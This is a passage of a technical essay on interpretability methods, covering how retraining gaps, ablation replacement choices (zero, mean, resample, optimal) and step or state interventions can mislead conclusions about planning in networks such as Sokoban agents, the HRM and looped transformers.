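so each action starts from the state that the previous action left behind. The median solution in the standard training levels takes 30 moves. Over such a level, DRC(9,1) makes 30 passes through its nine modules and could develop a route during all of them. It also carries three times as much memory as DRC(3,3).

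Even the smallest variant, DRC(1,1), uses the state it carries between actions. Taufeeque and colleagues found that thinking steps raise its solve rate. Their readout of its future box moves became more accurate over those steps, and over 60% of its circling moves disappeared. To train a DRC with no recurrence at all, a researcher must also clear its state before every action, as Guez and colleagues did for the agent that filtered the Boxoban levels.

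### A plan in a network without memory

The ResNet has no ticks and no memory, so it computes every move from scratch. If planning required recurrence, the ResNet should contain no plan. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by training a linear readout to predict, from the ResNet's activations at each square, which way a box would next move off that square.

The ResNet's readout reached an F1 score of 84.5%. An F1 score is high only if most predicted moves occur and most moves that occur were predicted. The score for DRC(3,3) was 86.4%, but on harder levels and with a readout that used 192 numbers per square instead of 1,024. The ResNet's readout could still predict box moves with about 80% accuracy 50 steps before they happened.

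The route seems to build up layer by layer, much as the DRC's does tick by tick. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained a separate readout on each layer, the scores rose over the first four layers to a maximum of 63.9%. They found no improvement in the plan as a level went on, as expected for a network that keeps nothing between moves. Bush and colleagues also reported preliminary evidence that a ResNet plans iteratively across its layers.

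Taufeeque and colleagues say the ResNet has a causal plan representation, but their evidence is weaker than for the DRC. They edited the DRC's activations and checked whether the agent changed its route. For the ResNet, they report only how well the readout predicts moves, which does not show whether the agent would follow an edited plan.

Still, the result makes it doubtful that a network needs recurrence to represent a plan. Recurrence may only help a network form better plans, or form them with fewer parameters. It may also matter more on larger boards, because a ResNet has a fixed number of layers in which to extend a route, while a recurrent network can run for more steps. The standard 8×8 levels are too small to test this well.

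If the ResNet also plans, the gap between its solve rate and the DRC's doesn't measure how much planning contributes to the DRC. Even if a non-recurrent network had matched the DRC's solve rate, the DRC might still have been planning, because both could have learned to plan.

### Replacing the two states of the HRM

Wang and colleagues attributed the HRM's results largely to its division into a slow and a fast module. ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC benchmark, tested this claim in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025). Its researchers replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and trained it in the same way.

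The ordinary transformer came within about 5 percentage points of the HRM without any tuning of its settings. The two scored about the same with one segment, and the HRM did better with more, but its lead shrank again as the number of segments grew further. The HRM also performs more computation per segment, which might explain some of its remaining advantage.

This comparison removed the hierarchy but kept the recurrence, because the ordinary transformer still ran for several segments and refined its earlier answer. The number of segments affected the score much more than the choice of module did. Running two segments instead of one added 13 points, and allowing eight refinements doubled the score on the public test tasks.

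The same analysis gives an example of a part that helps mainly during training. ARC Prize trained a network with up to 16 segments and then ran it for only one. It scored over 15 points higher than a network trained and tested with a single segment. Running the first network for more segments improved its score by less than that. A researcher who looked only at the retraining gap would therefore overestimate how much the finished network depends on refining its answers.

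On Sudoku, Rodrigues and Kang compared the HRM with four other networks of 25 to 28 million parameters. The best versions of two transformers with a single recurrent state solved 51.4% and 48.4% of 500 very hard puzzles. An ordinary transformer that made one pass solved at most 0.4%, and a GRU, a recurrent network that reads the puzzle cell by cell without revising an answer, solved none. Rodrigues and Kang found that the better recurrent transformer slightly outperformed the HRM. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), by Ren and Liu, reports that the HRM solved 54.5% on the same benchmark, which would put it slightly ahead of that transformer. Either way, the HRM's second state seems to make little difference to the solve rate.

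These small differences are also much smaller than the variation in a single network's score during training. The better recurrent transformer solved 34.4% of the puzzles after two epochs, 51.4% after four and 25.4% after six. The other one's solve rate fell from 48.4% to 9.6% between epochs four and six. Rodrigues and Kang highlighted each network's best result on the test puzzles, which favours networks whose scores fluctuate. Ren and Liu raised the HRM's score from 54.5% to 96.9% by combining augmentation methods, a far larger change than any that came from replacing its modules with another recurrent design.

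The difference between about 50% and 0.4% is too large to be noise, and Rodrigues and Kang take it as evidence that recurrence is necessary. But the transformer without recurrence also did far less computation. It applied its 8 layers once, while the recurrent transformer applied 8 layers 16 times, for a total of 128. The HRM applies 384 layers, because each of its 16 segments includes six updates of a four-layer module. The result shows that 8 layers are too few for these puzzles, at least with this training, but not whether 128 different layers would also fail.

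If a block of $L$ layers runs $T$ times, the network has the parameters of $L$ layers and a depth of $L \times T$. A network without repeated layers can match the parameter count or the depth, but not both. Rodrigues and Kang matched the parameter count, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of recurrence from the effect of depth.

### Matching the depth

The researcher can instead match the depth. A recurrent network with $L$ layers that runs $T$ times on a fixed input is equivalent to an ordinary network of depth $L \times T$ in which some layers have identical weights. An "untied" network of the same depth, which allows every layer to have different weights, could copy those weights and compute exactly the same answers. If the untied network does worse after training, the training must have failed to find a solution that the network can represent.

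Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, ran this comparison on a task where every intermediate step has a known answer. The input lists the links of a closed chain of 16 nodes in shuffled order, and the network must follow the chain for up to 15 hops from a given node. They compared a looped transformer with 3.2 million parameters, which runs a block of four layers eight times, with an untied 32-layer transformer with 25.7 million parameters. They trained five copies of each and counted a copy as successful if it reached 80% accuracy at every number of hops.

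| Training | Looped copies that succeeded | Untied copies that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.001, with extra supervision | not run | 2 of 5 |

Untied networks can learn the task without a loop, but their success depends partly on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. At 0.0003, four of the five untied copies succeeded. At the original rate of 0.001, the untied network failed, and longer training would probably not have helped, because its training loss had almost stopped falling after 30,000 of the 100,000 steps. That result alone would look like strong evidence that the task requires a loop. However, two copies succeeded at the original rate when Sesodia and colleagues trained some of the middle layers, as well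 as the last one, to predict the output.

The looped network learned the task over a wider range of learning rates than the untied one, and it may also handle longer chains better. With 32 nodes, one of three looped copies learned to follow the first six hops, while no untied copy got past the first. But the other two looped copies did no better than the untied ones. The looped networks also had different initial weights from the untied ones and received a signal marking the current pass, so sharing the weights may not account for the whole advantage.

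The two kinds of network worked differently inside, even when both succeeded. In most looped copies, successive nodes of the chain became readable to the readouts at about one hop per pass. In the untied copies trained at 0.0003, the nodes along the route mostly became readable only from about layer 25. With extra supervision of the middle layers, the untied network developed a more gradual sequence, similar to the looped network's. Similar solve rates are therefore poor evidence that two networks use the same process.

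Sesodia and colleagues also checked that the looped network used the nodes that the readouts found. Partway through a run, they replaced its state with the state from a run that began at another node on the same chain. The network then completed the other run's walk and gave that run's answer. In two of three copies, this happened every time if they replaced the state after the second pass or later. This is evidence about what a particular trained network does, which comparing success rates could not provide.

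Depth-matched comparisons give mixed results in language models as well. The clearest example in *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), is a 2025 experiment by Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues. They compared an ordinary 24-layer transformer with looped ones that also applied 24 layers in total but had only 12, 8, 6 or 4 distinct layers. The looped models' scores on mathematical problems differed from the ordinary model's by +5.0, −0.9, +0.5 and −4.5 points, respectively. All four scored higher than ordinary transformers with the same number of distinct layers and no repeats, so matching parameters instead of depth would have shown a consistent benefit from looping.

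Which model did better also depended on the score. The looped model with 12 different layers scored higher than the ordinary model at mathematics (34.3% against 29.3%) but was worse at predicting ordinary text. Le and colleagues point out that a benefit at a fixed number of parameters need not carry over to a fixed depth.

### How much of a gap can come from ease of training

Ease of training can explain an entire retraining gap, as the chain-following task shows. Its effect is harder to measure in Sokoban because the ResNet and the DRC differ in depth, memory and number of parameters. One clue is that the gap narrowed with more training. In the original experiment, DRC(3,3) solved 80% of the standard levels after 20 million steps and the ResNet solved 14%, a gap of 66 points. After a billion steps, the gap was 3 points.

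Taufeeque and colleagues trained their versions on standard levels for twice as long and tested them on medium levels too:

| Training steps | Standard: ResNet | Standard: DRC(3,3) | Gap | Medium: ResNet | Medium: DRC(3,3) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8% | 95.4% | 7.6 | 18.6% | 47.9% | 29.3 |
| 500 million | 93.1% | 97.9% | 4.8 | 39.7% | 66.6% | 26.9 |
| 1 billion | 95.4% | 99.2% | 3.8 | 50.0% | 70.4% | 20.4 |
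| 2 billion | 97.9% | 99.3% | 1.4 | 59.4% | 76.6% | 17.2 |

Much of the early gap clearly arose because the ResNet learned more slowly. It was still improving at two billion steps, so more training may also narrow the final gap of 17 points on medium levels. The rest could come from the DRC's memory, which lets it spread its computation over many moves, or from some other difference in design.

The final gap between the DRC and the ResNet is much larger on medium levels than on standard ones in percentage points, but slightly smaller in log odds (0.81 against 1.11). The log-odds figure for standard levels is imprecise, because the DRC failed only about 7 of the 1,000 test levels and the ResNet about 21. Even so, the direction of the difference depends on the scale, so these results don't establish that recurrence matters most where the network has to look ahead. The medium set also puts the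 ResNet at a disadvantage from the start, because it consists of levels that an agent without memory had failed.

Differences between implementations can be as large as differences between architectures. Guez and colleagues retrained an older agent called I2A, which uses a built-in model of the game, and it solved 84% of levels. Its creators had reported 90%, using a pretrained model and a continuous supply of new levels. This 6-point difference is twice the gap between the DRC and the ResNet. Taufeeque and colleagues also found it hard to reproduce the results of Guez and colleagues. Their DRC(3,3) and ResNet learned at rates compatible with the originals, but their DRC(1,1) did not.

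Before attributing a performance gap after retraining to the missing part, a researcher should tune the learning rate separately for each architecture, with the same number of attempts, and train several copies at each setting. Showing the whole learning curve also helps, because DRC(9,1) would have looked worse than DRC(3,3) on medium levels if Guez and colleagues had stopped early. If the gap persists, adding supervision to the middle layers is a good test.

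The researcher should also compare solve rates on the training problems. A network that solves few of these has had trouble learning, while one that solves many of them but few new problems has failed to generalize. When Guez and colleagues trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(1,1)'s solve rate was 33.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. For DRC(3,3), the gap was 6.5 points. More training would not necessarily close such a gap.

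A gap that remained after all these checks would be good evidence that recurrence helps networks learn the task, but much weaker evidence that the recurrent network plans. The looped transformer also had an advantage at following a chain, where there are no alternatives to choose between because each node has only one successor.

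## Choosing what replaces the removed part

When a researcher ablates part of a trained network, the later layers still take input from where that part was, so the researcher has to supply replacement values. Even switching the part off replaces its output with a value, usually zero.

Let $A(x)$ be the part's activation on input $x$, and let $M_A(x, a)$ be the network's output when a researcher sets that activation to $a$ and computes everything after it as usual. The intact output is $M(x) = M_A(x, A(x))$. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) write the main choices of $a$ in this notation. Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent random inputs, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over inputs, $\pi(x)$ is an edited version of $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart two outputs are.

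| Replacement | Value of $a$ | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | The part's average output and its variation between inputs | A value that the part may never produce |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ | The variation | The average |
| Resample | $A(X')$ | The link between the activation and the present input | An activation that belongs to another input |
| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$ | Whatever the edit changes | Whatever $x$ and its edited version share |
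| Optimal | $\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(M_A(X,a), M(X))]$ | The variation | The constant that keeps the outputs closest to the intact network's |

Counterfactual ablation is the only one of these methods that keeps any information about the current input. In Sokoban, $\pi$ might move a single wall. The activation from the edited level would still reflect the positions of the boxes and targets, and would differ only in whatever depends on that wall. This makes the method precise, but a researcher has to design a suitable edit for each kind of problem, and the ablation won't remove a route that doesn't pass near the wall.

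To compare zero and mean ablation, we can split the activation into its average and its variation, $A(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, points out that zero ablation removes both terms while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. In a transformer, each head adds its output to the residual stream, so zeroing a head is the same as deleting it. Mean ablation replaces the head with a fixed bias, as García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) explain in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*.

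Only $\delta(x)$ can carry information about future moves on a particular level, because $\mu$ is the same on every level. Removing $\mu$ can still stop the network from working, however.

### A head that looks both vital and idle

Suppose a network chooses between two moves by the sign of a score, and each move is correct half the time. One attention head outputs $h$, which is either 4 or 6. Later layers subtract 5 and then add other evidence $e$, which is +2 or −2 and always has the right sign:

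$$\text{score} = (h - 5) + e.$$

| Replacement for $h$ | $h - 5$ | Score when $e = +2$ | Score when $e = -2$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | −1 or +1 | +1 or +3 | −3 or −1 | 100% |
| Zero | −5 | −3 | −7 | 50% |
| Mean (5) | 0 | +2 | −2 | 100% |
| Resample | −1 or +1 | +1 or +3 | −3 or −1 | 100% |

Zero ablation makes the score negative every time, so accuracy falls to 50% and the head seems essential. Mean ablation leaves accuracy at 100%, which makes the same head seem unnecessary. The network needs the head's average output because the later layers subtract 5, but it can choose correctly without the variation between 4 and 6. Any constant between 3 and 7 would leave accuracy at 100%.

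"Idle" may also be too strong. If the head always agrees with the other evidence, the intact score is +3 or −3, and mean ablation shrinks it to +2 or −2. If the score is the log odds of one of the moves, the network's probability for the correct move falls from 95% to 88%, but its accuracy doesn't change.

When the head is the network's only evidence, all three replacements reduce accuracy to 50%, assuming that the network breaks ties at random. Without $e$, zero ablation gives a score of −5 every time, mean ablation gives a tie, and resampling gives a random sign.

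Some real heads seem to resemble the one in the example. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) describes a small transformer that learned to continue number sequences. Replacing the output of its first-layer heads with their average raised the mean squared error from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The error doubled but remained tiny, which suggests that these heads mostly add a constant.

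Zero is sometimes the milder choice. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that, in convolutional networks that classify small photographs, zeroing feature maps did significantly less damage than setting them to their average, even with a separate average for each location. This is probably because many convolutional channels are inactive at most locations, so zero is their most typical value.

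The same could easily be true in Sokoban. A channel might be 1 on the squares where the network is going to push a box to the right, and 0 everywhere else. If a square lies on such a route in a tenth of all levels, its average is 0.1, a value that never occurs there. Mean ablation would then give the later layers a weak signal of a route over most of the board. Zero is a normal value at each square, but the whole channel might be zero only before the network has found a route.

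### Deleted information and misleading information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can lower performance, which they argue is more useful than the usual description of these problems as distribution shift. The replacement can delete the information that $A(x)$ carried about the input. It can also add misleading information, which they call spoofing. The later layers may then respond as they would to a different input, or receive a contradictory combination of signals that never arose in training.

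They give the example of a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one part to tell them apart. Without that part's information, the best it can do is give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the activation from the other input, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong answer and the loss is infinite. Both interventions remove the same information, so the loss beyond $\log 2$ comes from the misleading information in the inserted activation.

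The choice of replacement matters a great deal when the removed part holds a plan. If a researcher overwrites the channels that hold a Sokoban route with their values from another level, the agent may push a box into a corner because the other route went that way. An agent with no route at all might fall back on heuristics and still solve the level. The drop in solve rate would then measure the harm done by a wrong plan, which may be much greater than the benefit of having a plan. However, if the agent's mistakes show it trying to follow the inserted route, they are better evidence that the channels hold a plan than the drop itself.

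Li and Janson use optimal ablation to try to measure the effect of deletion alone. It replaces the removed part with the constant $a^*$ that minimizes the average loss $g(a)$. They search for this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean and leaving the network's weights unchanged. No other replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower average loss. If the replacement is drawn at random, independently of the input, the average loss is $\mathbb{E}[g(a)]$, and an average can't be lower than the minimum, $g(a^*)$.

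They tested the methods on GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. The task was to complete sentences in which, for instance, Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives an apple to someone, who has to be John. They removed one part at a time and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

| Replacement | Average effect per part | Optimal ablation's effect as a share of this one (median part) |
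|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% |

For the median part, optimal ablation had about a ninth of the effect of zero ablation and a third of the effect of mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute all of the extra effect to misleading information, because the optimal constant contains no more information about the input than a zero does but causes less harm. If they are right, most of the effect researchers measure with the usual replacements has little to do with the information the part carried.

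The choice of replacement also changed which parts looked important. Li and Janson ranked the parts by their effect under each method and compared each ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which replaced the names in each sentence with other names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

For the median part, counterfactual ablation has almost as small an effect as optimal ablation, but its average effect is more than eight times as large. A minority of parts must account for this difference. They may be the parts that carry the names. If so, the edited sentence supplied a wrong name, while the optimal constant supplied no name.

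### How much the choice matters in recent studies

In more recent comparisons, the choice between zeros and means looks less important. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, picked out the parts that seemed most important for each of six tasks in five language models and removed them both ways. The accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for sets of attention heads and MLP layers, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for sets of individual neurons. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the five heads that mattered most for school mathematics problems in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means. That difference is well within the variation between samples of problems.

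These results are reassuring about the ranking of large effects, but they don't contradict Li and Janson. Two methods can agree closely because both add misleading information. In GPT-2 small, zero and mean ablation also had broadly similar average effects, but both were more than ten times the effect of optimal ablation.

A high correlation can also hide changes in the size of a selective effect. Li and Subramani calculated how much more a task suffers from the loss of its own neurons than from the loss of other tasks' neurons, a measure closely related to $S$. For one way of selecting neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, this gap was 19.9 points with zeros and 32.2 with means. Both numbers support the same conclusion, but a researcher looking for a 10-point effect in a Sokoban network could find it with one replacement and miss it with the other.

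It is much better to choose the replacement before running the main experiment, because a researcher who switches methods until the suspected part stands out can make that part look important even if it isn't. In a pilot experiment on competition mathematics, *Thinking Sparks!* used mean ablation on five suspected reasoning heads and on five other heads. Both ablations lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. The paper describes mean ablation as weakly discriminative and gives this as one reason for preferring zero ablation. But mean ablation might have failed to separate the two groups because they were equally important.

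### Where the gentler replacements go wrong

Mean ablation depends on which inputs go into the average. Li and Janson computed a separate mean for each position in the sentence, but only the longest sentences reach the last positions. At the very end, the mean would have been the activation from a single sentence and would have identified that sentence. They avoided this by pooling the late positions. A Sokoban researcher who takes a separate mean for each time step would face the same problem at late time steps, which only the levels with the longest solutions reach.

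Resampling uses an activation that the part really produces, but the network may be unable to produce it together with its other activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two activations that, plotted as a point, always lie within a circle of radius $r$. One input gives the point $(r, 0)$ and another gives $(0, r)$. Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the circle. The paper proves that the same thing eventually happens for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

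Suppose one channel in a Sokoban network marks pushes to the right and another marks pushes upward. If a researcher resamples only one of them from another level, the network may receive parts of two different routes. Resampling all the suspected channels from a single level would give it one complete route, but that route would still not fit the walls and boxes that the remaining channels represent.

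By contrast, an optimized constant can make a part look less important than it is. Suppose a head's output determines whether the network goes left or right, and right is correct on 90% of the test problems. The best constant is the output for "right", and accuracy falls by only 10 points. On a balanced set, replacing the same head would lower accuracy by 50 points. The intact network relies on the head equally in both cases, but a constant "right" is correct for most problems in the unbalanced set.

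Optimal ablation can also fit too many constants. The 59 plan channels in the Sokoban network cover 100 squares each, so it would fit 5,900 constants, or more if each tick had its own. That many constants could encode a good deal about the particular levels used to fit them, so the researcher should fit them on one set of levels and measure the drop on another. The look-ahead levels and their controls should also use the same constants, or $S$ will partly reflect a difference between two ablations.

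The best constant may also not resemble anything the part normally produces, because gradient descent can settle on any value that works, including one that works by an unnatural route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, demonstrated this danger with a different optimized method, which searches for a direction in the activations that changes a model's answer. They added hidden pathways to four language models that were inactive on every test prompt but could switch on when an intervention produced unusual activations. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", when the pathways involved individual units leaving their usual range, between 81% and 100% of the successful interventions worked mostly through the hidden pathways. Optimal ablation has a different aim, and its constants might not work through such unnatural routes, but it would be unwise to assume they don't.

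### Retraining after removal

A researcher can also train a new network with the replacement already in place. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker and colleagues proposed this for testing which parts of an input matter. Their procedure, "remove and retrain", overwrites the pixels that some method rates as most important, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network has learned from altered images, a drop in accuracy indicates that the missing pixels held useful information. The retraining takes a lot of compute, especially as they repeated it five times for each method and each share of pixels removed.

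When several inputs carry the same information, the results are hard to interpret because a retrained network can use whichever ones remain. Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy might not fall until all of them are gone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) identifies a further bias in the scores, connected with how blurry the importance maps are. Retraining therefore removes one source of error but leaves the scores biased.

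The larger difficulty for planning research is that retraining measures the retraining gap instead of the ablation drop. If a researcher removed the 59 plan channels from the Sokoban network and retrained the rest, the other 37 channels might learn to store routes. The solve rate might then recover completely, even if the original network had depended on the 59 channels for every move.

A similar remedy is to prepare the network for ablation from the beginning. Dropout, a common technique, sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, so the later layers learn to treat a zero as a missing contribution. Zero ablation should then measure the effect of deleting a part quite well. But Li and Janson point out that dropout also rewards the network for spreading the same computation over many parts, so each one matters less and a plan would be harder to locate. Dropout is useful for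 a researcher who is training a new network anyway, but not for studying a network that someone else has already trained.

Optimal ablation can be seen as a very restricted form of retraining that changes only the replacement. Because every weight stays the same, it still tests the original network.

### Which replacements to use and how to check them

Before choosing a value, the researcher should check that the code replaces the intended part. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a mistake in an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 small. The program zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed the outputs of all its heads, so the slice contained a little of each head's output. The correct method zeroes a head's output before the mixing. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation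 of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. A simple test is to confirm that, just before the mixing step, only the chosen head's numbers have changed.

Mean ablation is a sensible starting point in most cases. The researcher should compute the mean separately for each square or token position, over the look-ahead problems and the controls together. Plotting the part's activations on the intact network first can show whether zero would be a better starting point. If the activations are nearly always close to zero, as in the channel that marks a route, zero is better because the later layers usually receive values near it.

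Resample ablation is the best second result to report because its weakness differs from that of mean ablation. A mean carries little information about any particular input, but it may be an unnatural value. Resampling uses natural activations, which may carry misleading information from another input. If $S$ is similar under both methods, neither weakness is likely to explain it. Using several random draws for each problem reduces the noise in the resampling result. If resampling does far more damage than the mean, the researcher can fit an optimal constant, the one that does the least damage, to find out how small the effect becomes. For pairs of levels that differ in one wall, counterfactual ablation is a better second choice than resampling because the edited level it needs already exists.

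The last step is to measure whether the ablation pushed the network's activations outside their usual range. Researchers often check this only where they intervened. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its altered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, and describes this as well within natural variation. But the 5th and 95th percentiles it gives for natural similarity are 0.997 and 1.000, so a value just above 0.99 would be unusual. The paper's better argument is that shifts of comparable size at other positions did not have the same effect.

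Even an accurate measure of distance from natural activations can be a poor guide, because it doesn't show how the later layers respond. A large change $v$ to an activation $h$ is harmless if the next layer's weight matrix $W$ maps it to zero, since then $W(h + v) = Wh$. A small change can have a much larger effect if it activates a part of the network that is normally inactive. Liu and Chen tested whether distance could identify the interventions that had worked only because of a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance in all four models, because the interventions that relied on the planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did.

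Checking the later layers is therefore better, and Liu and Chen's method adapts easily to ablation. The researcher runs the intact network on many problems and records the 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles of each later unit's activations. After the ablation, the researcher measures what fraction of later activations fall outside these ranges. On new problems of the same kind, about 0.2% of the intact network's later activations should fall outside them, so 5% after the ablation would be a clear warning.

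The count doesn't show whether the unusual activations caused the drop. To find out, the researcher runs the ablated network again and clamps each later unit to its usual range, layer by layer. In the worked example, $h - 5$ normally lies between −1 and +1, and zero ablation makes it −5. Clamping moves it back to −1, and the score becomes +1 or −3. Accuracy returns to 100%, so the whole drop came from an activation outside its usual range. If the head had been the network's only evidence, clamping would have left accuracy at 50%. The researcher should also clamp the intact network, whose performance should barely change.

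A drop that survives clamping can still involve distribution shift, because every unit can stay within its range while the combination of values never occurs naturally. Clamping identified most of Liu and Chen's planted pathways when individual units left their ranges, but it caught at most 2.6% of cases when the pathways worked only through unusual combinations. They had some success with moving each layer's activations towards the 30 most similar natural ones before clamping, but this did no better than chance on one task in their newest model, Qwen2.5-7B.

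## Cutting steps or memory in a trained recurrent network

A recurrent network runs the same block many times, so a researcher can choose when to ablate as well as what to ablate. Varying the timing can show when the network depends on its hidden state and whether it is still working on the problem. Timing also makes the result harder to interpret, because a network that loses its hidden state halfway through a run still receives the puzzle as input and may rebuild what it lost.

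Suppose the network starts from a state $z_0$, updates it by $z_{k+1} = F(z_k, x)$ on puzzle $x$, and computes its answer from $z_T$. A researcher can then intervene in these ways:

| Operation | Change | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Run fewer or more steps | Compute the answer from $z_{T'}$ | Whether the network had finished, and whether its steps are interchangeable |
| Reset between actions | $z \leftarrow z_0$ before each action | Whether the network reuses work from earlier actions |
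| Zero at one step | $z_k \leftarrow 0$ | Whether the network needs the state then and cannot rebuild it in time |
| Freeze from one step onward | $z_j \leftarrow z_k$ for all $j > k$ | Whether later updates still matter |
| Transplant from another step | $z_k \leftarrow z_j$ | Whether progress made at one step is usable at another |
| Transplant from another puzzle | $z_k \leftarrow z'_k$ | Whether the state holds something specific to the puzzle |

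### Extra steps and resets

Running a network for longer, as thinking steps do in Sokoban, disrupts the network least of these operations. Thinking steps are close to what these networks encountered in training, because the board also stays the same whenever the agent walks into a wall. Bush and colleagues gave five thinking steps to DRC(9,1), which was trained with one tick per action, and their readout of its future moves grew more accurate over those steps. DRC(9,1) needed more steps to form a plan than the versions with several ticks per action.

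A gain from extra steps is a poor guide to whether a task needs planning. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, ran a small recursive network for more steps than it was trained with on several kinds of puzzle. The gains were largest on Sudoku and on filling in the missing operators of an arithmetic expression. They were limited on mazes, the task that most clearly requires finding a route, although mazes had more room for improvement than Sudoku. With the normal number of steps, the network solved 84.7% of the mazes and 98.4% of the Sudokus.

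Resetting the hidden state between actions tests more directly whether a network relies on stored plans. In *HRM-Agent*, Dang and Rawlinson (2025) adapted the HRM to move one square at a time through mazes whose doors open and close at random. They trained five networks that carried their states from one action to the next, and five whose states were reset to a constant vector before every action. Both versions reached the goal in about 99% of episodes. In the more varied mazes, the version that carried its states learned faster in four of the five runs.

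Dang and Rawlinson's comparison measures a retraining gap, although they call the reset version an ablation. The networks that carried their states may still depend on a stored route, and resetting the state of one of them after training would test this.

If the state in that experiment holds a route, it becomes out of date when a door closes on that route, but not when a door closes elsewhere. Resetting the state should therefore do less harm when the closed door is on the route, and might even help. If the state holds a map of the maze, it would be out of date in both cases.

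### The HRM on Sudoku

Rodrigues and Kang applied the other operations to the released HRM. Each run had 16 segments, numbered 0 to 15. They changed either the slow state, from which the network computes its answer, or the fast state. The intact network got 81.8% of cells right on 1,000 very hard puzzles. For transplants from other puzzles, they used 250 puzzle pairs, on which the intact network's accuracy was 78.3%.

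| Intervention | Slow state: change in cell accuracy | Fast state: change in cell accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroed at every segment | −19.3 | −19.3 |
| Zeroed at one segment | −6.8 (first) to −26.0 (last) | −1.0 at most |
| Frozen almost from the start | −9.1 | about 0 |
| Frozen from segment 4 | −2.0 | +0.2 |
| Replaced from another puzzle at segment 4 | −60.6 | −2.3 |
| Replaced from another puzzle at segment 15 | −66.7 | −0.1 |

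The single-segment results show that the slow state is more important than the fast state, a difference that doesn't appear when the states are zeroed at every segment. The network can rebuild its fast state almost completely after losing it once, but it recovers much less well from losing the slow state.

The loss of 19.3 points in cell accuracy leaves the HRM at 62.5%, about the same as the 61.9% that an ordinary transformer reached in one pass. That transformer solved almost no complete puzzles, so the ablated HRM probably solves hardly any either. Cell accuracy understates the damage because it includes the printed clues. One of the example puzzles has 23 clues, so a network that copied them and got every other cell wrong would still score 28%.

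Freezing the slow state near the start lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. (The freeze is at segment 1 in the study's text but at segment 0 in a figure caption.) The first segment or two therefore produce a state good enough to get about 73% of cells right, and all the later segments add 9 points. By segment 4, only 2 points remain to be gained.

Moving the slow state between segments of the same puzzle had small effects. Moving it from segment 9, 12 or 15 back to segment 2 raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points, while moving it from segment 10 forward to segments 13–15 lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that later states are improved versions of earlier ones. The directions of the effects fit that conclusion, but their small size mainly shows that little changes after the first few segments.

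Transplants between puzzles give the best evidence about what the slow state holds. A transplant at the last segment left 11.6% of cells correct, close to the 11.1% or so on which two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree. The network's answer had almost nothing to do with its own puzzle, but moved towards the donor puzzle and even overwrote some printed clues. After a transplant at segment 4, the network had eleven more segments to recover, with the correct puzzle as input throughout, yet only 17.7% of cells ended up correct. So the slow state holds a partial solution to a particular puzzle. Rodrigues and Kang also call it a "dynamic plan", a term that fits Sudoku poorly.

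### Why the last segment alone costs the most

Strangely, zeroing the slow state at only the last segment lowered performance by 26.0 points, while zeroing it at every segment lowered performance by 19.3 points.

The network computes its answer from this state, so damage at the end affects the output most directly. The network also has 15 more segments to rebuild the state after a zero at segment 0, but none after a zero at segment 15. The rise from 6.8 to 26.0 points would therefore appear even if the state mattered equally throughout the run. But this cannot explain why zeroing the state at every segment does less harm, because the network also has no time to rebuild it after the last zero.

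If the output had come directly from the zeros, every cell would have had the same vector and produced the same digit, so exactly 9 of the 81 would have been right. Accuracy was 55.8%, so the network must have partly rebuilt the slow state within the last segment.

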